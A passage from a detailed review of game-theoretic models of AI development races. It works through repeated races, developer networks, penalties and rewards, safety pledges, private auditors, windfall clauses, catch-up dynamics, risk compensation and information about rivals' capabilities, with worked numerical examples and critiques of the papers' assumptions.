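So a larger group widens the dilemma zone and almost eliminates the compliance zone. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the effect of extra teams depended on how far ahead the best team was likely to be. In this model, all developers are equally capable and any of them can win by being the only one to cut corners, so adding developers creates more opportunities for that to happen. The effect would be weaker if some developers were too far behind to win even without precautions.

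### Longer races

The prize matters less the more rounds it takes to reach. With B at 10,000 and b at 4, the prize is worth as much as the entire market over 2,500 rounds, so a race is short if it takes far fewer rounds than that and long if it takes far more. A round has no fixed length in calendar time.

Han and colleagues use a million rounds for their long race. The table below compares developers that are always safe with developers that are always unsafe in races of intermediate length, using the same formulas and keeping the other values unchanged.

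| Rounds to the goal | Prize per round for each of two safe developers | Mutual safety pays more above | Always-safe play is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 33% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 33% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 33% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 33% | any risk |

The third column stays at 33 percent only by coincidence, and it would change if the chance of detection were different. At 10,000 rounds the dilemma disappears, and beyond that it reverses: developers become more careful than is good for their earnings.

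For example, with a setback risk of 20 percent in the million-round race, two safe developers earn 1.0 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 1.2 each. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 1.8, because half the time customers desert the unsafe rival and the safe developer gets the whole market. The unsafe developer in that pairing earns 0.97. A developer therefore earns more by being safe, whichever kind of rival it faces, so everyone ends up safe and earns 1.0 instead of 1.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which safety plays the role usually played by racing.

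Han and colleagues conclude that in this part of the long race, policy should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring less. But "social welfare" in the model means the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to users and bystanders. Counting that harm would shift the boundaries. In the short race, if each setback harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, unsafe development would be best overall only up to a risk of 17 percent, instead of 33.

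The conclusion about excess caution also has a problem when unsafe development goes undetected (p_fo = 0). Mutual safety then has the higher payoff above a setback risk of 50 percent. Always-safe play is risk-dominant only above 64 percent, so developers who always play safe are not too cautious. The excess caution comes from conditional developers, whose strategy is risk-dominant from 25 percent upwards. But a conditional developer facing an unsafe one skips precautions in every round after the first, so by the model's own rule it should run nearly the full setback risk. The payoff formula omits this risk, and including it moves the boundary from 25 to 50 percent, which removes the excess caution. Developers are then too cautious only when customers often catch unsafe developers and punish them by buying from safe ones.

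Han and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their model fixes the length of the race, although scandals over unsafe products might delay the goal for everybody. Artificial general intelligence might also require several breakthroughs, each with its own race, and some could be short and others long.

### Networks of rivals

Everyone in that population is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate networks in which developers race against and copy only their neighbours. They set β to 1, so a developer almost always copies a clearly richer neighbour. The payoffs are otherwise the same as in the short and long races above.

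As a baseline, Cimpeanu and colleagues used 100 developers who were all linked to one another. They also used a square lattice of 32 by 32, or 1,024 developers, each with four neighbours. The remaining networks were scale-free. Each had 1,000 developers with four links on average, but most developers had only a few links and a handful, the hubs, had a great many. The researchers grew these networks in two ways. In one, each new developer links to two existing developers and is more likely to choose those that already have many links. In the other, the new developer links to both ends of a randomly chosen link, which creates triangles, so a developer's rivals are often each other's rivals too.

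The lattice changed very little. Some safe development survived where there had been none, but only near the top of the dilemma zone. Using eight neighbours instead of four made no real difference either. The payoffs suggest that unsafe development spreads because a lone unsafe developer earns more than its safe neighbours, which then start copying it. At a risk of 60 percent, it collects 242 from its four races, while each neighbour collects 155 from three safe rivals and the unsafe one. Safe developers can survive along a straight border between the two groups, where they earn 155 and the unsafe developers earn 152. But strategies start out scattered at random, so few borders are straight.

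On the scale-free networks, unsafe development fell clearly in much of the dilemma zone of the short race, and it fell further in networks with many triangles. The drop was largest at risks of about 65 to 78 percent. There was hardly any drop at the lower end of the zone, where Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulation would still be necessary.

Hubs produce this effect because a developer's score is the sum of all its races. Consider a hub with 50 rivals, most of which have only two links, at a risk of 60 percent. A developer with two links can earn at most 121, so it will copy the hub whether the hub is safe or unsafe. An unsafe hub does very well at first, but its income falls to 50 × 30.6, or 1,530, as its neighbours imitate it. A safe hub whose neighbours imitate it ends up with 50 × 51, or 2,550. Unlike a developer in a large crowd, a hub is affected by the behaviour it spreads,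 so safe hubs score higher when hubs are then compared with each other, directly or through neighbours they share.

The same arithmetic explains why the effect is weak at low risk. With the risk at 40 percent, once each hub has converted its neighbours, the safe hub earns 2,550 and the unsafe hub 2,295. The safe hub gets this advantage of 255 only if it survives the early phase, when the unsafe hub still has safe neighbours to exploit.

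Cimpeanu and colleagues also ran a version that divides each developer's total payoff by its number of links, which could represent a cost of maintaining each link. If the hubs' advantage comes from adding up payoffs, this should remove it, and the results did return to roughly those of the lattice. Unequal connections therefore reduce unsafe development only if they also give well-connected developers much higher payoffs.

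In the long race, hubs favour unsafe development. By the model's standard this is usually an improvement, because developers in that race were otherwise too cautious. But in some cases unsafe development also became more common where mutual safety would have produced higher payoffs.

### A few committed safe players

Cimpeanu and colleagues also turned some developers into "zealots", who always develop safely. They converted developers in order of how many links they had, starting with the most connected.

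In the short race, with a setback risk of 50 percent, unsafe development dropped sharply as the hubs became zealots. Converting developers with a medium number of links reduced it a little more, and then the effect levelled off. Converting these developers first and the hubs last produced no such sharp drop. At a risk of 10 percent, where unsafe development has a higher payoff, converting the hubs reduced it only gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues consider this attractive for a regulator who does not know the true risk, because a mistake would do little harm.

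The long race shifts to safety much more easily. One zealot at the largest hub, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe. This held at a risk of 30 percent, where developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe, and at 10 percent, where they do not. The result is less remarkable than it sounds, because only the influence of the hubs had kept unsafe development going. In these runs customers detected unsafe development 60 percent of the time, and at both levels of risk a developer earned more in each single race by being safe, whether its rival was safe or unsafe.

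Zealots achieve much less when they are too few or in the wrong network. In one test of the short race, Cimpeanu and colleagues turned a random tenth of the hubs into zealots. They gave these zealots either the winnings of a developer moving at twice the normal speed or a subsidy so large that any neighbour comparing itself with them would copy them. Neither version improved the outcome much.

In the population where everyone is linked to everyone, making 10 percent of the members zealots had very little effect on the rest. When the risk is 50 percent and the other 90 percent of members are unsafe, an unsafe developer earns about 42 per race on average and a safe one about 7, because the unsafe developers win the prizes. The other members therefore have no reason to copy the zealots.

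### Whether frontier laboratories form such a network

Cimpeanu and colleagues say they cannot be sure what the network among real AI developers looks like, but they argue that it is probably very unequal. They cite studies of alliances between firms and of co-authorship among scientists. Those studies show that some firms and researchers have far more partners than others, but not who races against whom or whether laboratories copy their rivals' safety practices.

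A large network may be a fair picture of the AI industry as a whole. According to The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, there are hundreds of AI races with different objectives, from digital marketing to military hardware, some between companies and others between countries. A large company may take part in dozens and a start-up in one or two. The large company would then resemble a hub in the network, and smaller firms might well imitate it.

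The race to transformative AI has no hubs, because the handful of laboratories in it all compete with one another and so have the same number of links. In the simulations, every link is also a separate race with its own prize of 10,000 units, so a hub with 50 links can win 50 times. If there is only one race to transformative AI, a well-known laboratory can win only once, and the mechanism that made hubs safe would not apply.

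The version with N developers fits that situation better, and its results are much less encouraging. With five laboratories and s at 1.5, the dilemma zone reaches from 33 to 94 percent. A single committed laboratory would not shrink it, because each of the other four would still get a fifth of the prize if everyone stayed safe and the whole prize, sooner, if it alone cut corners. The committed laboratory's example would matter only if it had some power over the others that the model does not include, such as a lead they could not close or the authority to set rules for them.

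## Adding rules: penalties, rewards, pledges, auditors and shared profits

In the basic repeated race, a careful developer can influence a careless one only by example. Later models let developers slow each other down, help each other or sign agreements, and some add regulators, users or a rule for sharing the prize. Several of these models keep the short race, with unsafe developers moving 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Developers then do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 percent, but safe behaviour spreads only once the risk exceeds 78 percent. A useful rule lowers the second threshold towards the first.

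### Slowing down a careless rival

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) added developers that always play safe and punish rivals that don't. After a rival skips precautions, the punisher reduces the rival's speed by s_β and its own by s_α. The punisher might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it.

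Suppose both lose the same amount of speed, a. The careless developer is still the faster of the two and wins the prize, but it needs more rounds, r = (W − a)/(s − a), so it earns less per round. Punishing is then risk-dominant over unsafe development if

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

(The paper prints 2Wr in this formula but 2W/r in the line before it.) In a race of 100 rounds, the boundary falls from 78 percent to 72 percent if a is 0.5 and to 60 percent if a is 1. If a is 1.5 or more, it falls to 33 percent, because neither developer finishes. Strong punishment therefore works in this model even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender.

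I would not put much weight on that last result, because it depends on developers judging success by earnings per round. A developer that cared only about winning the 10,000 units would mind much less if the race took 198 rounds instead of 67.

Punishers also do not last. When no unsafe developers are left, punishers earn exactly what other safe developers earn, so the population can drift towards safe developers that never punish. Unsafe development then returns, and the cycle starts again.

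The opposite problem arises when punishment slows the offender much more than the punisher. If the punisher loses 0.3 and the offender 1, their speeds fall to 0.7 and 0.5. The punisher then wins the race, and its prize is worth about 70 per round. Against another punisher it gets 50. An unsafe developer gets nothing against a punisher and, if there is no risk, 75 against another unsafe developer. Punishing is therefore risk-dominant even when skipping precautions is harmless, and everyone earns 50 instead of 75. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and it appeared in their low-risk zone whenever punishment was efficient enough.

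That conclusion is again based only on the developers' payoffs. If each setback hurt outsiders as much as it hurt the developer, the same penalty would be beneficial at a risk of 25 percent.

### Helping a careful one

In the same paper, a different kind of safe developer rewards safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff. The rival gains s_β in speed and the helper loses s_α. Rewarding is risk-dominant over unsafe development if

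p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s),

so it improves on ordinary safe development only if the help is worth more than it costs. In one of the paper's examples, s_β is 3 and s_α is 1.5, which puts the boundary at 44 percent. But a developer that receives this help moves at four times its normal speed, which is hard to imagine between competitors. If the gain is 0.5 and the cost 0.1, the boundary is 69 percent.

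Developers that reward others never become common, because ordinary safe developers accept the help and give none back. But they can still displace unsafe developers before ordinary safe ones replace them. Where the risk is low, unsafe developers soon replace the ordinary safe ones, so rewards do not cause over-regulation. In the dilemma zone, penalties usually reduced unsafe development more than rewards did. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and penalties when the risk is clearly high.

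### Pledges that developers may refuse

To penalise only the harmful cases, a regulator would have to know the risk and the gain in speed. The data for estimating these are usually missing early in a technology's development, as Han (2023) points out in *Evolutionary game theory*. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem by letting developers choose whether to be bound by a safety commitment.

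Before each race, two developers may agree to play safe. The agreement holds only if both sign, and only a developer that signs and then cheats can be punished. The population contains five types:

- refusers that play unsafe
- refusers that play safe anyway
- signatories that keep their word and punish cheats
- signatories that keep their word but leave the punishing to others
- signatories that cheat

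Honest signatories don't play safe against a refuser. They race.

That threat accounts for most of the pledge's effect. Leaving aside the market income and the small cost of signing, two honest signatories earn 50 each. If either side refuses, both race and earn 75(1 − p_r). Signing is therefore risk-dominant over openly unsafe development when 50 > 75(1 − p_r), which means a risk above 33 percent. Mutual safety starts to earn more than mutual racing at the same threshold, so the dilemma zone disappears. Below 33 percent, developers refuse and keep racing without a penalty, which avoids the over-regulation of the previous model.

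Pledges are most vulnerable to cheats, who sign and then break them. If punishing sets the punisher back by 0.3 and the offender by 1, an honest signatory beats a cheat to the prize. If it sets both back by 1, the cheat wins, and cheating is risk-dominant over honest signing when the risk is below about 60 percent. Han and colleagues found cheats in their population in this second case. This finding qualifies the claim in their abstract that pledges produce beneficial outcomes in every short race. They got similar results when an outside institution did the punishing instead of the other signatory.

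Their pledges are between two developers. With five developers and a pledge that binds only once all five have signed, the same calculation still gives a boundary of 33 percent, compared with 94 percent without a pledge. If even one developer refuses, all five return to the ordinary race, and the one that refuses may not share the others' view of the risk.

Pledges also leave outsiders unprotected. When the risk of a setback is 25 percent, no developer in this model has a reason to sign a pledge, however much a setback would harm everyone else.

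### Auditors who may slack

Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments set safety targets and license private regulators to check that companies meet them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such a market in *Both eyes open* (2023), with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A careful regulator spends 1 more than a slack one and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while a slack regulator catches none. A caught company must slow down to half the safe speed.

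Companies see how careful their regulator is before they choose. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a careful regulator. The government can't see which regulators are careful, so it has to pay them by results. The model compares two ways of doing this. A bounty pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that fails to catch an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following.

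| Companies are | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, slack regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, slack regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a careful regulator deters companies from being unsafe and then has none to catch. The bounty in the table doesn't cover a careful regulator's costs even when every company is unsafe. A large enough bounty would cover them, but only until companies adjusted to their regulator. After that, a careful regulator's payoff is −1 whatever the bounty is.

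The vigilant payment works if it exceeds the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 here, but it shouldn't be much larger. Above about 2.8, careful regulators make money even when companies stay unsafe, so they persist in low-risk markets, where the model counts their work as over-regulation. Even the right payment doesn't keep every regulator careful. If companies become safe out of habit, slack regulators earn 1.2 and careful ones 0.2 (first row), so more regulators become slack and unsafe companies return.

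The detection rate can also be too high. Bova and colleagues found that a rate of about 60 percent made companies switch to safety at roughly the level of risk where they do better if they are all safe. A higher rate deterred risks that the companies would have been better off taking. In an illustration for large language models, Bova and colleagues put the risk of disaster at about 50 percent, assumed that skipping precautions made development about four times as fast, and concluded that auditing would mostly over-regulate. This conclusion follows from counting only the companies' payoffs, because at four times the speed, companies benefit from cutting corners until the risk reaches 75 percent. When the model also included harm to outsiders equal to 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology early, auditing looked much better.

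They also compared the market with a government that does its own inspections at the same detection rate. The government removed the dilemma zone completely but over-regulated far more than the market did, because it never stopped inspecting. The comparison assumes that only private regulators can become lax.

### Users who can walk away

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes users in its model, alongside developers and regulators. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce them. Members of each group copy the more successful members of their own group. Following the rules costs a developer c_P. Enforcing them costs a regulator c_R, plus v each time it punishes an unsafe developer. The punished developer loses u.

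In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever people use AI, whether or not they enforce the rules, so they always earn more by not enforcing them. Developers therefore go unpunished, however severe the official penalty, and none of them follows the rules. Users still adopt the unsafe system if it does them more good than harm.

One remedy is a reward, b_fo, for catching an unsafe developer. If x is the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who comply, enforcing pays when

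x(1 − y)(b_fo − v) > c_R.

Suppose c_R is 1, b_fo − v is 4 and everyone adopts. Enforcing benefits regulators only while more than a quarter of developers break the rules, so the balance is at 75 percent compliance. This is a milder form of the bounty problem. Harsher punishment doesn't raise compliance. Developers are indifferent between complying and breaking the rules when the share of regulators who enforce is c_P/u, so doubling the punishment u halves the share who enforce at the balance point and leaves compliance at 75 percent. Users keep adopting as long as the harm from an unsafe system is less than three times the benefit from a safe one.

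The other remedy is to publish regulators' records, so that users can refuse any system whose regulator has a bad one. A lax regulator then loses its funding, b_R. If developers comply, a regulator gains from enforcing the rules when x × b_R > c_R, where x is the share of users willing to adopt under a good regulator and c_R is the cost of enforcement. With b_R at 4 and c_R at 1, that share must be more than a quarter. With a smaller share, regulators can't recover their costs, which gives users more reason to distrust them. If enforcement costs more than the funding, the remedy fails however many users take part.

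More recent papers also study this question. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play a version of the game. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated interactions between users and developers, and finds that developers can shift growing risks onto users who trust them fully. Easier monitoring helps because users can then match their trust to what developers actually do.

User trust seems to me a weaker check on a race to transformative AI than on ordinary products. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, developers pay for precautions in money and don't race each other for a prize, so they don't face the pressure of a close rival. Users also can't opt out of a shared hazard the way they can decline to use a chatbot.

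### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause changes the prize instead of policing conduct. Developers promise in advance that whoever wins will give away a share τ of its extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* puts this into the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. The added parameter is donation enmity, d, which measures how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The clause multiplies the ordinary enmity between firms by

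(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Losing becomes less painful, so the runner-up has less reason to undercut the leader, and the leader can afford to be safer.

In the earlier example, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 gave the leader a safety of 0.6. If d is 0.4, a pledge of 53 percent lowers enmity to 0.3 and makes the leader completely safe. The leader gives up about a fifth of the value of winning but no longer faces a 40 percent chance of disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79, and the runner-up also gains.

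If firms know everyone's capabilities, the leader gains from signing a suitable clause as long as d is below 1/(1 + s), where s is its safety without the clause. Here that limit is 0.63. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains nothing from signing.

Before anyone knows who is ahead, a firm deciding whether to sign a full pledge compares its expected payoff from the race with its payoff in a safe world where the winner gives everything away. With two firms, μ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, the race is worth 0.58 to each firm, so the pledge is worth signing if d, the firm's dislike of the donations, is below 0.42. The pledge becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms, the race is worth only 0.33 to each and the limit on d rises to 0.67, so firms would sign even if they disliked the donations somewhat more than a rival's victory.

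If firms think the causes the clause funds are nearly as bad as disaster, the clause barely reduces enmity and leaves the winner much worse off, so no firm signs. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, which stops firms from benefiting without signing but lets any one of them block it.

### When the enforcer is unreliable

All of these arrangements need someone to notice broken rules and respond, and modellers mostly choose how well this enforcement works. Weakening the enforcer in a model shows how much that choice matters.

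An institution could punish unsafe developers without any pledges, cutting their speed from 1.5 to 0.5 as in one version of the pledge model. If it catches each unsafe developer with a fixed probability at the start of the race, and only the prize counts as a payoff, safe development spreads when the risk is above the following levels.

| Chance of being caught | Safe development is risk-dominant above |
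|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 63% or more | any risk |

The same penalty leaves more than half of the dilemma zone in place at a detection rate of 25 percent and already over-regulates slightly at 50 percent. These models don't show which rate a real regulator would achieve.

The vigilant payment to auditors similarly assumes that the government always finds out when a slack auditor has let an unsafe company through. If the government finds out with probability q, the payment must exceed 1/q instead of 1. The payment of 1.2 then works only if the government discovers at least 83 percent of the failures, which would make it better at spotting unsafe companies than the careful auditors, who catch 60 percent. The scheme makes more sense if failures come to light later, for instance through accidents, but for transformative AI that may be too late. Bova and colleagues say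 that the government needs its own capacity to monitor companies. They leave out regulatory capture, but warn that with a large enough prize at stake, companies could offer auditors more than the government does.

A firm that wins a race to transformative AI might be powerful enough to ignore the promise it made under a windfall clause. If rivals think there is an even chance that the winner will pay, a 53 percent pledge has the effect of a 26 percent one, and the leader's safety in the example is 0.73 instead of 1.

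Some of these models let the enforcer fail, which is an improvement on assuming a perfect one. But they correct for this failure by adding a government that rewards good regulators, or users who can recognise them, and assume that the government or users are competent. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues still list how developers, users and regulators influence one another as a direction for future research.

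The assumption that rules will be enforced is hardest to defend between countries, because no government has authority over all the players. Bova and colleagues expect large economies to avoid enforcing rules that would put them behind their rivals. States would then neglect enforcement for the same reason developers neglect safety, and none of these models includes this competition between states.

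## Leads, catching up and cheaper safety

In the earlier models, a developer that starts behind can get ahead only by skipping precautions or by luck at the finish. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a trailing developer catch up by learning.

In one model, two states compete to be the first to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a state that starts at level 1 can catch up with a rival at level 2 or overtake it.

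In every period, each state either waits or tries to use the technology. Its knowledge limits how capable a version it can use. A state at level 2 can use a level-2 version, which it has only just learned to build, or a weaker level-1 version, which it understands better. An attempt can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hits both states. The more capable version is more likely to win. The chance of disaster is the "full risk" if a state uses the best version it can build, and the smaller "partial risk" if it uses the version one level below. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins safely. If both states try in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, and a coin toss settles ties.

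The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. The game can have several equilibria. Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest chance of disaster, so their results show how dangerous a race is when the two states coordinate as well as they can.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

In one of the paper's examples, the full risk is 11 percent, the partial risk is 1 percent, the chance of learning is 1 percent per period, and the level-2 version fails harmlessly 75 percent of the time. If the level-1 version fails harmlessly 86 percent of the time, a state at level 1 that uses it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 that uses a version of the same capability has a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Solving the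 model with these values gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster.

| Enmity | One state at level 2, the other at level 1 | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.1, both states wait until one reaches level 3. At 0.5, the leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. Once enmity passes about 0.79, the laggard also makes an attempt, although it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

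The laggard gambles because waiting is nearly as bad for it as disaster. With enmity at 0.9, a laggard that waits expects a payoff of about −0.88. A disaster would be only 0.12 worse, while a win would be 0.88 better. Gambling carries an 11 percent chance of disaster, which lowers the laggard's expected payoff by about 0.013, and a 3 percent chance of winning, which raises it by about 0.026. If the laggard catches up, it has an even chance of winning with a version it understands, so it stops gambling.

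A laggard that is too weak doesn't gamble either. Stafford and colleagues show that its decision depends on enmity multiplied by the probability that an attempt with the level-1 version ends the race, in victory or disaster. If this product is no more than twice the partial risk, both states wait and there is no danger. Between this threshold and a second, higher one, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, and above the second the reverse is true. They prove this pattern for a low partial risk, an intermediate full risk, and learning that is either slow enough or fast enough.

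So the safest race is often one in which the laggard has no realistic chance. The danger rises as the laggard becomes capable enough to gamble, then falls if it draws level. This rise and fall doesn't occur in Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race with public capabilities, where a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. In their model, a runner-up far enough behind can't win even without precautions. In this model, the laggard always has some chance, and knowledge has a second use, which is to make a given level of performance safer.

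The result also holds when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it, and a similar result holds when even level 3 carries some risk. With three states and intermediate enmity, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard. When a disaster would hurt every state, the leader has an additional reason to hurry, because winning early prevents the laggard from causing one.

If two hostile powers are in the dangerous range, outsiders might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But the wrong amount of help could turn a hopeless laggard into a reckless one. Stafford and colleagues caution against reading their results as advice to do either, and suggest reducing enmity instead, since lower enmity never raises the risk in their model. A companion draft, *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022),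 studies races in which states can share knowledge. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers shared civilian technology with countries that promised not to build weapons.

Both states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* learn at a fixed rate and at no cost, so the laggard can't respond by investing more in research. A state's lead also doesn't affect its chance of success in an attempt. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a race ended once one side was far enough ahead, states would take the most risk when the lead was close to that point.

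### Making the strongest version safer

If researchers make the most capable version of a technology less dangerous, states that were avoiding it may start to use it, and the risk from this wider use can outweigh the safety improvement. Economists call this risk compensation.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate it with a race in which one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The partial risk is 5 percent, and the chance of learning is 25 percent per period. The level-1 version fails harmlessly half the time, and the level-2 version 5 percent of the time. Solving the model for different values of the full risk gives these chances that the race ends in disaster.

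| Full risk per attempt | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

With enmity at 0.3 and a full risk of 25 percent, both states wait while one is ahead, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. At a full risk of 18 percent, the leader uses the weaker version at once, and both would use the strongest version in a tie. At 15 percent, each state uses the best version it has, whatever its position. Cutting the full risk from 25 to 15 percent thus quadruples the overall risk, which starts at 4 percent. Further cuts lower the overall risk, but even a full risk barely above the partial risk of 5 percent leaves it at about 5 percent, still higher than at the start.

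The same improvement lowers the risk from 27 to 16 percent when enmity is 0.6, because the states were already using their strongest versions at 25 percent and those versions are now safer. Hostile states do respond badly to an earlier improvement, from 40 to 25 percent, by starting to use these versions.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over a more powerful one. In the example, with enmity at 0.3 and a full risk of 18 percent, lowering the partial risk from 5 to 1 percent reduces the overall risk from 9 percent to less than 2 percent. This is partly because states in a tie then prefer the weaker version.

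### The safety-performance trade-off model

The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applies the same idea to companies. Its page describes a scenario in which a breakthrough lets developers align many AI systems, or make them act according to human values, with little loss of performance. Every company learns the method, yet several years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

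Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive tools for studying AI competition, made the app with Robert Trager, one of the model's designers. Users set the parameters for two scenarios and compare the outcomes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a closely related model in which developers split their spending between safety, which lowers the probability of disaster, and performance, which makes them more competitive. The app plots the trade-off as a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the curve outwards, so a company can become safer at the same performance or perform better at the same risk.

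A version with two identical companies is simple enough to solve by hand (its numbers are illustrative and are not the app's settings). Each company chooses a performance level p and wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined performance. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability p/a, where a higher a means better safety methods. The payoffs are the same as in the one-shot race. In equilibrium, both companies choose

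p = ae/(2 + e), which makes the risk p/a = e/(2 + e).

The risk does not depend on a, the quality of the safety methods. With enmity at 0.5 and a at 10, both companies choose a performance of 2, and the risk is 20 percent. If a breakthrough doubles a to 20, both choose a performance of 4, and the risk is still 20 percent. Neither company becomes more likely to win, because its rival makes the same change.

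A different rule for picking the winner can make the breakthrough harmful. Suppose the winner depends on the difference in performance instead of the ratio, so that a company d units ahead wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/2)). The equilibrium risk is then 1 − 4/(ea). With enmity at 0.5, it is 20 percent when a is 10 and 60 percent when a is 20. Doubling a halves the danger added by an extra unit of performance but doesn't change how much that unit adds to a company's chance of winning, so both companies push much further. Modeling Cooperation also find that total risk can rise, but only under a particular rule for picking the winner and if the safety method works at every level of performance. They consider this combination highly unlikely in practice.

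Risk compensation fails when companies can't turn the gain into performance. Modeling Cooperation use the term "performance boundary" for the highest performance that companies can practically reach. If the boundary in the example is 2, the companies can't move up to 4, and doubling a halves the risk to 10 percent. If the boundary is 3, the risk falls to 15 percent. Modeling Cooperation draw the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary. They note that better safety methods might also help researchers raise the boundary, which the model leaves out.

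The effect also disappears if greater capability isn't dangerous in itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the risk depends only on how many precautions the winner has taken. If precautions slowed teams half as much, the leader's safety level under the undercutting argument would be 2Δ/e instead of Δ/e. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk would fall from 40 percent to zero. Whether easier precautions reduce danger therefore depends on whether developers can use them to deploy something more powerful and more dangerous.

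### Risk compensation without a race

None of this requires competition. The forum post *notes on risk compensation* describes a single laboratory that chooses the capability, C, of the system it deploys after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory gets a payoff of C + k, where k is how much it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. Its best choice is C = S − k, or 0 if S is smaller than k.

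With k at 1 and S at 1, the laboratory deploys nothing and there is no danger. If S rises to 2, it deploys a system with a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and at 4 the chance falls to 47 percent. With k at 0, the chance is 37 percent however much safety work others do. The post compares this to car safety, citing a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, which found that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

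The calculation assumes that the laboratory has no upper limit on capability and responds at once. In reality, safety work protects people until developers have adjusted to it. One commenter added that developers compensate only if they are already showing "meaningful restraint", holding back a lot because of the danger, and doubted that they were. The post's author agreed that there was little restraint at the time, but expected this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The commenter also pointed out that much safety research shows people how dangerous a system is. Such research can make a cautious developer more cautious, but the formula leaves it out.

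### What each state knows

Knowledge of a rival's position is a separate influence on risk, which Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and its published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine. They take the one-shot race with two states and add luck. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer no longer wins for certain. With an advantage of d, it wins with probability

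1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and 73 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the original one, in which the smallest advantage is enough.

The paper's main example sets the maximum capability μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Solving its equations numerically gives these approximate risks of disaster.

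| Decisiveness (m) | No capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No limit (one-shot race) | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Ignorance is still the safest condition, as in the 2013 model. Making both capabilities public raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it when m is below that. In this example the harm from openness also fades at very high values of m, and the last row is almost an exact tie. (For the one-shot limit, the published paper prints a condition under which public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. At this enmity it requires μ to exceed 2.84, but the paper's own limiting strategies put the threshold at about 1.44.)

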